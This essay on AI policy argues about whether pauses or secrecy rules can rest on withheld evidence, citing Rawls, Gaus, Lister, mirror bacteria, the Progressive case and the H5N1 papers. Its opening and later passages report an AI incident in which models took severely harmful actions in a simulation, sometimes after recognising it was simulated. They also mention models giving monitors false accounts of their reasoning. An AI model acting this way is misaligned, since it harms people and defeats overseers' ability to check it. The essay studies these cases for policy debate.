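Anthropic also concludes that the industry should slow down. It argues that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and that safety research needs time to catch up. This argument holds only if the research will fall further behind at the present pace, and the published evidence on that is mixed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. This looks like progress, but the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly,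 that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real one. Ruth might think 30% alarming enough to justify limiting the pace of development, while Sam might think the companies are fixing the problem. Most of the data that could settle their disagreement is inside the companies, so the late 2026 calls for inspection and containment pass the removal test more clearly than those for a particular pace.

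### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists have shown how a group can call for a ban on a dangerous line of research without asking anyone to take its evidence on trust. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would use the reverse. Nobody has made one, and it could not evolve from existing life. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that nobody should make one.

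Their reasoning is easy to follow in outline. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and no countermeasure could protect whole ecosystems. The benefits seemed small by comparison, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. The group recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria "not be permitted", and that governments prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or set of proteins.

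The article came with a 299-page technical report, which openly discusses whether to draw attention to the danger at all and accepts that doing so is not always wise. It gives two reasons for publishing. The first is that well-meaning scientists would probably build mirror bacteria eventually if nobody warned them. The second is that making one within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, so a malicious reader could do little with the report for now, while governments could use the time to put controls in place. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that George Church, a geneticist who signed the article, has said a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. If he is right, the technical barrier is less reassuring than the report suggests, but silence about the danger would not have kept the methods secret either.

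The group kept quiet at first. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Kevin Esvelt of MIT took the worry to the microbiologist David Relman over dinner in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. By early 2024, a larger group was asking experts to disprove the hypothesis. In the second half of that year, its members briefed the White House, the UN and several governments to avoid surprising anyone, and then published. Nearly three years passed between the dinner and the article, but when the scientists publicly called for a ban, they published their evidence with it.

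Outsiders have been able to use that evidence to judge the risks for themselves. James Smith, who leads a fund set up to study the problem, told 80,000 Hours that a UNESCO committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells, that the British government thought their creation should be prevented, and that a German expert committee had endorsed the analysis of the risks. Others disagree. Ornes quotes Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, who would put mirror life at about "position 382" on a list of threats to humanity. Some critics point out that certain sugars already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in pathogens, and that the immune system can recognise both. They could not have made such a precise objection to one step of the argument if they had seen only a summary saying that unnamed experts were worried.

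The limits of the published case are also public. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, note that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. Researchers still disagree about whether to allow a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that builds proteins. Some want one for making medicines, while others regard it as the natural place to stop. Smith says nobody really knows how close a mirror ribosome would bring us to a mirror cell. Disclosure can't resolve this, because the evidence does not exist yet.

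AI companies cannot always copy this example. Publication was fairly safe because a malicious reader would still have needed many years of difficult work, whereas someone who learns of a flaw in today's encryption might exploit it within days. Society also had little to lose from the proposed ban, and some of the scientists calling for it were giving up their own ambition, which made them easier to believe. But advocates who fear that nobody will be able to control a very capable AI can publish their reasons as safely as the biologists did.

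### Knowing which evidence mattered

Advocates who apply the removal test to themselves have to say what they would believe if they had never seen the secret evidence, and they may not know. They can't forget a frightening test result, so they can only estimate how much it affected them. They have an incentive to estimate low, because a small effect means that their public case is sufficient.

An error of this kind can change the result. Suppose an advocate started at 1%, as Sam did, and the secret evidence raised her estimate to about 9%, but she believes it only doubled her odds. Working backwards, she will report that the open evidence alone puts the risk at about 5%, well above the 2% threshold. She will then sincerely tell citizens that the law does not depend on anything she is withholding.

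The secret may also have changed how she reads the public evidence. Someone who has spent a year reading alarming internal transcripts will probably find the published Mythos 5 transcript more sinister than a newcomer would, and may think its meaning is plain to everyone. MIRI's researchers could have a subtler version of this problem. If the failure of their private programme is part of why they think controlling a superhuman AI is so hard, some of their confidence rests on failed attempts that outsiders have never examined.

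Anthropic's study of Mythos 5 is a useful comparison because the reason the model kept giving for its behaviour explained little of it. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Researchers can't rewind or copy an advocate, but they can give the open case to people who have never seen the withheld evidence and ask what they conclude.

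A company could do this fairly cheaply by giving a few dozen capable outsiders the published case for a law, and nothing else, and asking each to estimate the risk before discussing it with anyone. They should not be told that insiders have seen something worse, since that would hint at the withheld evidence. If most of their estimates were well above the threshold, the company would have much better grounds for saying that its withheld evidence only adds detail. If they clustered around 1% while its own staff were at 9%, the company would know that its staff's estimate depended mostly on the withheld evidence, and it could publish that finding without revealing the evidence itself.

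## Who owes public reasons, and for what

Calls for an AI pause that depend on withheld evidence seem open to the objection that restrictions need disclosed grounds, though many theorists of public reason would limit this requirement. Some do not extend it to claims of fact. Others apply it only to officials, so companies and campaigners may argue as they like. The objection also depends on the assumption that only people who want to restrict AI, and not those who want to build it, have to justify themselves.

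### Claims of fact

Most disputes about AI policy are factual. Supporters and opponents of a pause agree that it would be unacceptable for AI to kill people, but opponents doubt that it will or that a pause would prevent it.

Political philosophers have mostly worried about disagreements that aren't about facts. *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification* (Bellolio 2025) quotes Hobbes's observation that people endlessly dispute right and wrong but not geometry, because geometry doesn't affect anyone's ambition, profit or lust. Hobbes added that they would dispute geometry too if it affected somebody's power to rule. Facts about AI now affect a great deal of power and money, which gives people a motive to dispute them.

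The philosopher Harry Brighouse argued in 1998 that public justification forbids appeals to controversial moral claims but allows controversial empirical ones. He reasoned that moral beliefs are closely tied to a person's idea of a good life, and that revising them significantly may change her identity, while revising her empirical beliefs would not. Andrew Lister made a similar argument in 2007. As Bellolio quotes him, disputes about supply and demand do not create the moral problem that public reason is meant to solve, whereas a law based on one religion's view of salvation does.

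If this is right, the objection to secret grounds is much weaker. Learning that a language model can supply a missing step in making a virus is alarming, but it does not require a citizen to give up her way of life. A legislature could then impose a pause to prevent deaths, a goal everyone shares, even if many people doubt the factual premise behind it. Neither Brighouse nor Lister was writing about secret evidence, and someone could exempt disputed facts without exempting hidden ones. But the appeal to identity gives no basis for treating the two differently.

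Another argument for the exemption is that experts can settle factual disputes. People generally agree that they should ask a doctor about an illness and an engineer about a bridge, but they have no agreed authority on ethics. The political theorist Brian Barry compared giving creationism equal time in schools to giving half the astronomy budget to astrology. On this view, someone who rejects what the experts have established is unreasonable on that point, and nobody has to justify the facts to her.

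Bellolio objects that exempting facts from public justification would let officials use any facts they like. Donald Trump has called climate change a Chinese hoax, Jair Bolsonaro has called it a Marxist conspiracy, and Javier Milei has called it a socialist lie. If facts were exempt, public reason would provide no grounds for objecting to a policy based on any of these claims. A president could likewise invent a danger as a pretext for banning a rival's AI models. Bellolio gives three arguments for a duty to justify facts.

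The inseparability argument is that people's factual and moral beliefs are too entangled for a theory to treat them separately. Christianity, for example, depends on the factual claim that the resurrection happened. Research on cultural cognition finds that people tend to accept factual claims that fit their outlook and reject those that don't. In the United States, a person's opinion about the climate has come to signal their political membership. People also classify things differently. Both sides in the abortion debate may value life and autonomy, but they disagree about whether a fetus is a person.

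This argument applies unevenly to AI. Hardly anybody's identity depends on how many steps towards a weapon a chatbot supplied in a test. But when a model gives its monitors a false account of its reasoning, two engineers who read the same transcript may disagree about whether to call it deception or an error. A company that reports that its model deceived people, but withholds the transcript, has made that judgment for everyone.

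The equivalence argument is simpler and uses a case from the philosopher Klemens Kappel, in which two people have the same values and oppose each other on a policy only because they disagree about one fact. That fact decides whether the state will coerce them, so Bellolio sees no reason to hold it to a lower standard than a moral premise. For centuries the Catholic Church supported its claim to rule in Europe with a decree in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave the popes the western empire. The claim combined a moral premise, that people should respect ancient decrees, with a factual one, that Constantine had issued this decree. Because scholars had the text, they were eventually able to show that it was an eighth-century forgery.

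This is Bellolio's best argument for the case of AI, because many people who disagree about a pause are in the position of Kappel's pair. Sam, who put the risk at 1% and would support a restriction at 2%, has no moral disagreement with the laboratory. They are divided by a test result that he cannot see.

The argument from epistemic pluralism is a reply to the appeal to experts. Citizens disagree about whom to trust and what counts as knowledge. For Rawls, a reasonable person is mainly someone willing to cooperate with others on fair terms, and a person can do that and still believe the earth is flat. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that conservatives who reject climate science reason no worse than liberals who accept it. Both groups defer to people they take to be knowledgeable and well disposed towards them, and the liberals have been luckier in whom they trust. Bellolio concludes that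 those who were unlucky in whom they trusted are still entitled to a justification, though the government need not adopt their views or put creationism in biology textbooks.

This entitlement is hard to define. If a sincere flat-earther could defeat every law that assumes a round earth, government would be impossible, but without that power he seems to be entitled only to an explanation. Bellolio leaves open how officials should fulfil the duty. But even an entitlement to an explanation counts against a pause based on sealed evidence, since neither people who trust mainstream science nor people who distrust it can examine that evidence.

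### Divided experts

A more basic difficulty with appealing to experts on AI is that they disagree. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the median specialist forecaster's. Rawls allowed citizens to rely on the conclusions of science only when these are not controversial. Badano reports in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* that some of Rawls's followers require a wide consensus among the relevant scientists, others require one in society at large, and others have dropped the requirement.

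If consensus is necessary, a legislature may not rely on either a high or a low estimate of AI risk. The political theorists Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich say that reasonable disagreement over science forces people to retreat to shared ground. For AI, this would include the published incidents and the fact that well-informed people disagree so widely. These facts give good support to inspections and perhaps to a short delay while researchers learn more, but much less to a long pause, which would be justified only if one side's estimate were right.

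Badano thinks it is a mistake to require consensus, because scientists cannot avoid making value judgements about which reasonable people differ. They have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to err in each direction. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. In one study of American science and engineering departments, 41% of the women and 47.2% of the men stayed for the whole period. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the probability of getting one at least as large by chance, the *p*-value, is below 0.05. One respectable test gives 0.047 for this difference and another gives exactly 0.05. Whether the study found a disparity therefore depends on which test the researchers choose and how they treat a value of exactly 0.05. If they think it worse to overlook discrimination than to spend money on an unnecessary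 programme, they should choose the test that is less likely to miss a disparity. Badano thinks scientists advising a government should choose that test, because every reasonable conception of justice gives equal opportunity priority over saving public money.

A laboratory that tests whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon has to make the same kind of choice. A false alarm costs the company revenue and deprives users of a useful product, while a missed danger could kill people. Badano's reasoning would probably favour the more sensitive test, but reasonable people could still set the threshold in different places. A company that says only that its model crossed the threshold, without saying where the threshold is, withholds a value judgement as well as a fact, so even Brighouse's exemption would not cover everything it withholds. The company could usually publish the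 threshold without helping an attacker.

### Officials, campaigners and companies

Rawls thought that citizens have a moral duty, which he called the duty of civility, to be ready to explain to one another how the political positions they support rest on public reasons. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Duty of civility*, call it one of the central innovations of his theory and note that it applies to both officials and ordinary citizens. Rawls expects judges, legislators, ministers and candidates for office to state their reasons, while other citizens fulfil the duty by asking which laws they would support as ideal legislators and by rejecting officials who ignore public reason. The duty is not a legal one because a legal duty would violate freedom of speech.

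Rawls distinguishes this political forum from what he calls the background culture, which includes churches, universities and scientific societies. Public reason does not apply there, or to the media, so people may argue on any grounds. A senator who votes for an AI pause would therefore have to give public reasons for it, while the employees who described their fears to Axios would not. It is less clear whether campaigners would, because Rawls's 1997 essay mentions only candidates and their campaign managers, while *Political Liberalism*, as Badano points out, also includes citizens engaged in political advocacy.

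Lister (2007), in *Public Reason and Moral Compromise*, thinks that public reason limits what citizens may decide, not what they may say. On this view, citizens may debate the existence of God in a newspaper, but they may not adopt a policy that can be justified only by assuming that God exists, or that God does not. Gaus and Kevin Vallier also doubt that individuals have a duty of civility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think citizens may offer religious reasons for a law, since these may justify it to some people even if others reject those reasons.

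On Lister's view, a campaigner does nothing wrong by citing evidence she cannot show. But if only the secret evidence could justify the law she wants, she may be asking for one that no legislator can legitimately pass. The legislator would have to get the evidence released, find enough other support for the pause, or vote against it.

Rawls also limits the need for public reasons to constitutional essentials, such as voting rights and basic liberties, and matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of wealth. A compulsory wait between AI models looks more like ordinary regulation, so legislators might support it for reasons they never defend in public. Critics doubt that anyone can draw this line, since almost every law affects rights or resources. Even if someone can, a ban on releasing model weights affects free expression, and a halt lasting years would take a great deal of wealth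 from some people. It would therefore be much easier to exempt a short wait from the need for public reasons than a long pause.

Badano would extend the duty to scientists who advise governments, because their value judgements can determine policy without anyone noticing. Suppose that during the Covid pandemic, ministers asked Britain's scientific advisers whether a lockdown was still necessary to stop infections from growing. If the advisers gave special weight to the interests of industry, they would want stronger evidence before saying yes, and ministers might lift the lockdown because of a priority that nobody had defended. Ministers are not experts, so they could not be expected to detect this. Badano concludes that advisers must use values that reasonable citizens could accept, and that researchers have a lighter duty to be open about the value judgements in their work, so that advisers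 can trace and check them.

Badano does not discuss AI companies, which do research, brief officials and campaign for laws, often using the same results for all three. Government advisers are not supposed to advocate policies, but if their influence on the facts that ministers hear is enough to give them a duty, a company that briefs officials privately and stands to gain or lose from the outcome presumably has one too. At the least, it would have a researcher's duty to be open about its value judgements. Rawls wanted public debate to be free from "the curse of money" and worried about corporate interests distorting it through campaign contributions, but a company that controls the evidence could distort it without making any.

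### A promise to disclose later

Rawls lets people appeal to a religious or philosophical doctrine in political debate at any time, provided that somebody in due course gives public reasons sufficient to support their conclusion. He calls this condition the proviso, and he thought the abolitionists and the American civil rights movement met it because their religious arguments supported the basic values of the constitution. An advocate whose evidence is dangerous to publish might also hope to rely on the proviso, by asking for a pause now and promising to publish her reasons when it is safe.

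Rawls asks who must satisfy the proviso, and whether they must do so the same day or later, but he answers only that people must act in good faith and work out the details in practice. This gives the advocate some flexibility. A year's delay is not obviously too long, and a regulator could publish the evidence for her.

Still, the proviso addresses a different problem. A preacher who cites the Good Samaritan in support of a welfare law tells her listeners immediately what moves her, and anyone else can supply the public reasons, since these are familiar political values. The advocate of a pause has already stated the public value, safety, but she withholds the fact that connects it to the law, and hardly anyone else can supply that. Unlike a sermon, a pause also coerces developers from its first day, while people are still waiting for the public reasons.

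For these reasons, a bare promise of later disclosure probably does not satisfy the proviso. It comes closer if it sets a date, if someone other than the advocate holds the evidence and must release it, and if the pause lapses if the evidence isn't published by then. Even so, it works only for temporary dangers, such as an encryption flaw that people will have fixed by then. If publication never becomes safe, the evidence cannot be published "in due course".

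Rawls's principle of legitimacy gives the advocate a better argument. In the 1997 essay, he says that officials exercise power properly only if they sincerely believe that the reasons they "would offer", were they to state them, are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens might accept them. A minister who had read the sealed evidence, and was confident that it would persuade any reasonable person, could satisfy this principle without disclosing it. But in the same essay Rawls expects officials to explain their reasons to citizens, and describes public justification as an argument addressed to others that appeals to "facts open to public view". He was probably thinking of officials who have not stated their reasons but could if asked, which the minister with the sealed evidence could not do.

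### The presumption of liberty

If the legislature has no adequate public reason for a pause, developers are free to carry on only if there is a presumption in favour of liberty. In Gaus's version (2010, *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*), a law is eligible only if every member of the public thinks it is better than having no law on the matter, even taking into account the coercion it involves. The philosopher James Boettcher points out that this kind of view gives objectors a lot of power, since a reason that only one qualified citizen recognises might be enough to block a law.

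Gaus and his followers often support the presumption of liberty with an example from Stanley Benn. A man sits on a beach splitting pebbles. He does not have to justify this to a woman who walks past, but if she handcuffs him to make him stop, she has to justify that to him. Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, reply that the example proves very little, because when a case involves only one moral concern, there is naturally a presumption in favour of it. Splitting pebbles endangers nobody, so only liberty is at stake, but we cannot assume the same about training a very capable AI.

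There is a better case for the presumption. Almost everything people do imposes some risk on others who have not agreed to it, including driving, flying aircraft over houses and publishing scientific results. If each of these needed a justification that all reasonable people accepted, the most anxious could stop the rest from doing anything. A pause also harms people who have not agreed to it, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find. The presumption does not give anybody a right to endanger others, because a government may still stop an activity once someone has shown that it is dangerous. It seems fair to ask for that before closing a laboratory.

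The contrary view is that permission to build dangerous AI needs a justification as well. Its supporters could argue as follows:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk of death requires a justification that they could reasonably accept, whether an official or a private company exposes them to it.
2. Some reasonable citizens conclude from the public evidence that developers are exposing them to such a risk, and they have not consented.
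3. The state takes part in this by protecting the developers' property and enforcing their contracts.
4. The state therefore owes these citizens a justification for allowing the work to continue.

The third premise is that some people would be coerced even if there were no law on AI. For example, the police would still remove a protester who chained herself to the gates of a data centre. Boettcher makes a similar but more general argument about economic policy. If a state fails to guarantee health care or regulate employment, and workers face pressures in the labour market that it could have prevented, its inaction may sustain a form of coercion and need justifying too.

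Defenders of liberty will object to the second premise because people can believe they are in danger when they are not. But public reason generally depends on what reasonable people have grounds to believe. Tess, who puts the risk at 0.1%, can object to a pause even if the danger turns out to be real, so Ruth, who puts it at 5%, can presumably object to the lack of one.

The comparison with driving is more troublesome, but it favours developers less than it first appears to. People put up with the risks of traffic under licensing, speed limits and compulsory insurance, and most who bear those risks also benefit from the roads. A driver who injures someone can usually compensate her through an insurer, but no company could compensate anyone for human extinction, and nobody needs a comparable licence to train a frontier model. The argument from imposed risk can require that AI development take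 place under rules that make the risk acceptable, rather than with everyone's consent. This would justify stopping development only until such rules exist.

### Withheld evidence of safety

Developers withhold evidence too. A company that begins to train a more capable model relies on its own judgement that it can control the result, and the public sees only part of the basis for that judgement. The company redacts parts of its risk reports, and it gives California its assessments of internally used models in confidence. The evidence can be inadequate even when the conclusion is right, as METR found in one of Anthropic's reports.

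If citizens cannot assess secret evidence that AI is dangerous, they also cannot assess secret evidence that it is safe. An opponent of a pause therefore seems inconsistent if she dismisses a laboratory's warning but accepts a company's reassurance when both rest on secret evidence. She can avoid the inconsistency by appealing to the presumption of liberty, because the company then needs no justification and she can ignore its safety claims. Without that presumption, both sides have to make their case from what they publish.

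### Three defaults and one pause

To see the effect of the default, suppose a legislature can choose a pause, a compulsory wait between models, compulsory audits, or no new law. Based on the open evidence, Ruth, Sam and Tess rank these options as follows.

| Citizen | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Pause | Wait | Audits | No law |
| Sam | Audits | Wait | No law | Pause |
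| Tess | Audits | No law | Wait | Pause |

With Gaus's default, a measure is eligible only if all three citizens prefer it to no law. Sam and Tess reject the pause, and Tess rejects the wait, so only audits are eligible. Suppose instead that the default is a pause, and developers may resume work only on terms that everyone prefers to it. Ruth doesn't prefer any terms to a pause, so the pause continues. Changing the default reverses the verdict on the pause, even though the citizens and the evidence are the same.

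Disclosing the laboratory's secret would not change either result. If Sam saw it, he would share Ruth's ranking, but Tess could still block the pause under Gaus's default, and Ruth could still insist on it under the other default. When a single objector is enough, disclosure changes the result only if it persuades every remaining objector.

Lister (2011), in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, describes a third possibility, in which public reason requires that everyone accept the kind of reasons on which the legislature decides, rather than the law itself. The default is then to exclude unacceptable reasons from deliberation, rather than to leave the matter unregulated. If people share the relevant values but weigh them differently, the legislature can settle the disagreement by an ordinary vote. Lister prefers this version, partly because letting any reasonable objector block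 a law could rule out most policies aimed at social justice.

If Ruth, Sam and Tess vote on the open evidence, audits win, since they beat the pause and the wait by two votes to one and all three voters prefer them to no law. If Sam could consider the secret evidence, he would vote with Ruth and the pause would win. The secret evidence therefore matters most on Lister's version. Lister does not discuss withheld evidence, but if it counts as a reason that legislators must leave out, they would have to ignore both the laboratory's warning and the companies' unpublished reassurances. They could still legitimately impose a pause if a majority thought the open evidence supported one, even if Tess dissented.

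Supporters of a pause might get a similar result from Gaus's theory by changing what they compare the pause with. Gaus defends some redistributive taxes by treating them as part of a whole system of property. Nearly everyone prefers any of several such systems to having no property rights, so all of them are eligible and a vote can choose between them. One could treat AI law the same way. If "no law" meant no liability for damage done by AI and no penalty for stealing a model, Tess might prefer even a pause, which would then be eligible. But if she may compare each new rule separately with current law, she can block the pause.

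Lister argues that reasonable people will disagree about how to group policies for this purpose and how to measure coercion, and so about which laws are eligible. He therefore thinks public justification can be an ideal for a society to aim at, but not a threshold that a law must pass before it has authority. On this view, an opponent of a pause who relies on the presumption of liberty would have to defend her choice of what to compare the pause with, as well as her estimate of the risk.

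## Rules that keep AI research secret

A secrecy mandate, meaning a law or binding rule against publishing certain research, stops people from publishing their evidence. An AI pause does not, though a campaigner for one may withhold her own. To judge a secrecy mandate, citizens need to know how dangerous the forbidden information is, how easily people could find it elsewhere, and what they lose if nobody may publish it. The best evidence on these questions is often the information itself, so a mandate can prevent citizens from seeing the evidence that it is mistaken.

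A pause also limits what people can learn, since nobody finds out how the models it prevents would have behaved. But critics can still publish experiments on existing models, and legislators who read them may decide to lift the pause. A law might instead forbid publishing a class of training methods because they would make dangerous AI cheap to build. A researcher who tried one of these methods and found that it fails on large models would have a reason to narrow the law, but publishing the finding would be illegal. Millidge's experience suggests that such failures are common.

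This self-concealing problem does not arise in the same way when people withhold only their own work. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its reports but does not forbid others from publishing the same facts, and MIRI's 2018 policy bound only MIRI. The problem is worst when a mandate covers both a dangerous idea and the tests of that idea, or forbids people from revealing that officials have suppressed anything.

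### Secret laws and laws that protect secrets

A law that protects secrets can itself be public. Anyone can read the US Atomic Energy Act without learning the nuclear weapons design data it restricts. A secret law is one whose own terms citizens cannot read. Nelson (2019), in *Secret Law Revisited*, points out that such laws create a conflict between the principle that a law must be made known and the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. A person may be held liable for breaking a rule she had no way to learn.

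The philosopher Christopher Kutz discussed these laws in *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009) and again in 2013. According to Nelson, Kutz mainly aimed in 2013 to group together laws that are hard to reconcile with a duty to obey because of an asymmetry of information. A secrecy mandate that everyone can read largely avoids this objection, because a programmer who is forbidden to publish a training method at least knows what the law requires and can campaign against it.

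Nelson adds that a law can be obscure without being secret. A technical annex that only engineers understand is merely obscure, but a list of banned topics that officials show only to selected laboratories is secret law. For Nelson, obscurity becomes objectionable when it frustrates citizens' evident need for information.

*Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) describes how common secret law has become in American national security. For example, the government kept secret the basic rules for putting people on the No-Fly List and taking them off it. The government can also interpret a public statute in secret. The Brennan Center's *The New Era of Secret Law* gives the example of the torture memos, in which Justice Department lawyers concluded that the laws against torture did not bind officials interrogating suspected members of Al Qaeda or the Taliban. The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill argues, in a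 2015 article summarised by beSpacific, that the US constitutional norm against secret law is stronger than the one against secret facts.

Manes thinks some secret laws are worse than others. He would ask how much a law affects people outside the government, how novel and unforeseeable it is, how much detail officials disclose about it, and how deep and long-lasting the secrecy is. A secret rule about what scientists may publish would do badly on the first question, because it applies directly to private citizens.

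A mandate on AI research could begin as a public law and become partly secret. A precise list of forbidden methods would be an attention hazard, because a developer who meant to evade the law could read it as a list of promising ideas. So officials would have a reason to publish only a broad category and keep the list secret. The Underground Thomist, a blog on natural law, says many of China's rules about state secrets are themselves secret, so people cannot know whether they are breaking them.

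### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a detailed draft treaty that would restrict AI research, ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require approval for those above 10²² (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They call the thresholds guesses and accept that governments are not yet willing to sign. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think limits on computation would fail without such restrictions.

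Their reason is that better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. They cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, so a run of 10²² FLOPs would then achieve what takes 10²⁴ now. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week, and the draft would let people own that many chips without monitoring.

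The draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop;
- ways of spreading training across many places or evading the limits on computation;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities. An international Research Controls division would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to the division. They would have to prevent anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. They would also have to punish violations and set up secure systems to contain accidental discoveries.

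The division could redefine what counts as restricted. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the definition immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Other countries would send representatives to the division but could not overrule the council, so a French or Kenyan researcher might have to obey a rule her own government opposed.

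The articles on research do not require the division to publish its boundaries, its reasons or any disagreement among its members. The division would have to answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie. This would help the researchers who asked, but answers kept private would gradually form a body of secret law. The draft protects whistleblowers who report hidden training runs, but it is less clear whether it would protect an official who reported that the division had banned harmless work.

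The technical body would also test models and could share details with the public if its head thought this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Evidence that some banned research was safer than people had feared would not obviously qualify. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular, detailed reports despite its confidentiality rules, so the new body might publish more than it had to. Under the draft, a country that attacked a data centre to stop a forbidden project would have to say publicly what it was targeting, why, and when it would stop, but nobody would have to give the public a similar statement about a ban on a line of research.

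Citizens can currently assess much of the case for these restrictions, because the estimate of threefold yearly progress comes from published research on models and their training. If progress slowed to a factor of 1.2 a year, the hundredfold fall would take about 25 years, and the restrictions would be much less urgent. Under the treaty, outsiders would struggle to detect such a slowdown, because they could no longer read about the newest methods.

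### The hydrogen bomb article

Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. Since 1946 the Act has treated information about atomic weapons as restricted from the moment it exists, unless officials release it. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained how unusual this was. The government had to show only that the information met the Act's definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act specified, not that anyone had classified or leaked it.

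In February 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The department replied that much of the article was restricted and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued. The judge, Robert Warren, stopped publication in March and explained why in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979).

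Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country to build one sooner. He relied on a "disparity of risk": wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about a nuclear war. Anyone can assess this argument, and one can object that it favours censorship whenever the feared harm is large enough, however unlikely.

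The factual question was harder for outsiders to judge. Morland said his information was already public, but Warren, drawing on a statement by the physicist Hans Bethe, found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe*, an introduction to letters between Bethe and Ray Kidder, that Kidder, a nuclear weapons designer at the Livermore Laboratory, became the star witness for the magazine. The public could read excerpts from both sides' sworn statements in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, but not the disputed passages. Warren also heard arguments in private when the magazine asked him to lift the injunction, as he records in a later *Memorandum and Order* (Warren).

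Warren had considered appointing independent experts, but thought they would only add to the opinions on each side. He offered mediation by a panel with security clearance. It would have had two weapons scientists and two media representatives chosen from the parties' nominees, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The parties did not accept the offer.

He also saw no reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, and for most questions about nuclear weapons he was right. But the magazine's editor wanted to show that the secrecy was ineffective, and an accurate account by a writer without access to secrets would have been excellent evidence of that. The injunction suppressed this evidence along with the dangerous information. The lawsuit itself provided some evidence for the editor's claim, since the government would probably not have sued over an article that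 was completely wrong.

The injunction blocked the article for about six months. The government then dropped the case as moot, and the courts never decided whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional. Parker (2009) notes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the magazine published the article in November 1979 but that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent.

### The bird flu papers

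In late 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each found mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. The board recommended publishing the finding that H5N1 could adapt in this way but leaving out details that would help someone make such a virus.

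The board's recommendation was not binding. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies, agreed with it, and that *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. The board made its recommendation in December, but The Hindu's *Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers* (2012) says that members first went on record with their reasons in early February. For several weeks, outsiders knew what the board wanted withheld but had no public explanation from its members.

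The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought neither paper would let someone misuse the research in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the data might help health officials monitor the virus and choose vaccines, and that other countries might cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding useful information. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses did spread through the air and appeared as lethal as the original strain. They doubted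 the data would help much soon, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

The board met in closed session, heard a classified briefing and used unpublished data on how the virus was spreading, so outsiders could not tell who was right. But they could see that the members disagreed mainly about whether one set of viruses was still lethal, and that a third of them thought the danger serious enough to keep the results secret. The board's change of position is also weaker evidence of an initial mistake than it may seem, because the authors had since revised the papers and clarified important points.

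### What outsiders could judge

In both cases, people who had seen the sensitive material were known to oppose the restriction. An outsider who cannot read a document learns little when an official calls it dangerous, but learns more when qualified people with access disagree and give their reasons. The NSABB told outsiders more than the court did, because it reported how many members were on each side and where they differed. Warren said only that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" could hold opposite opinions.

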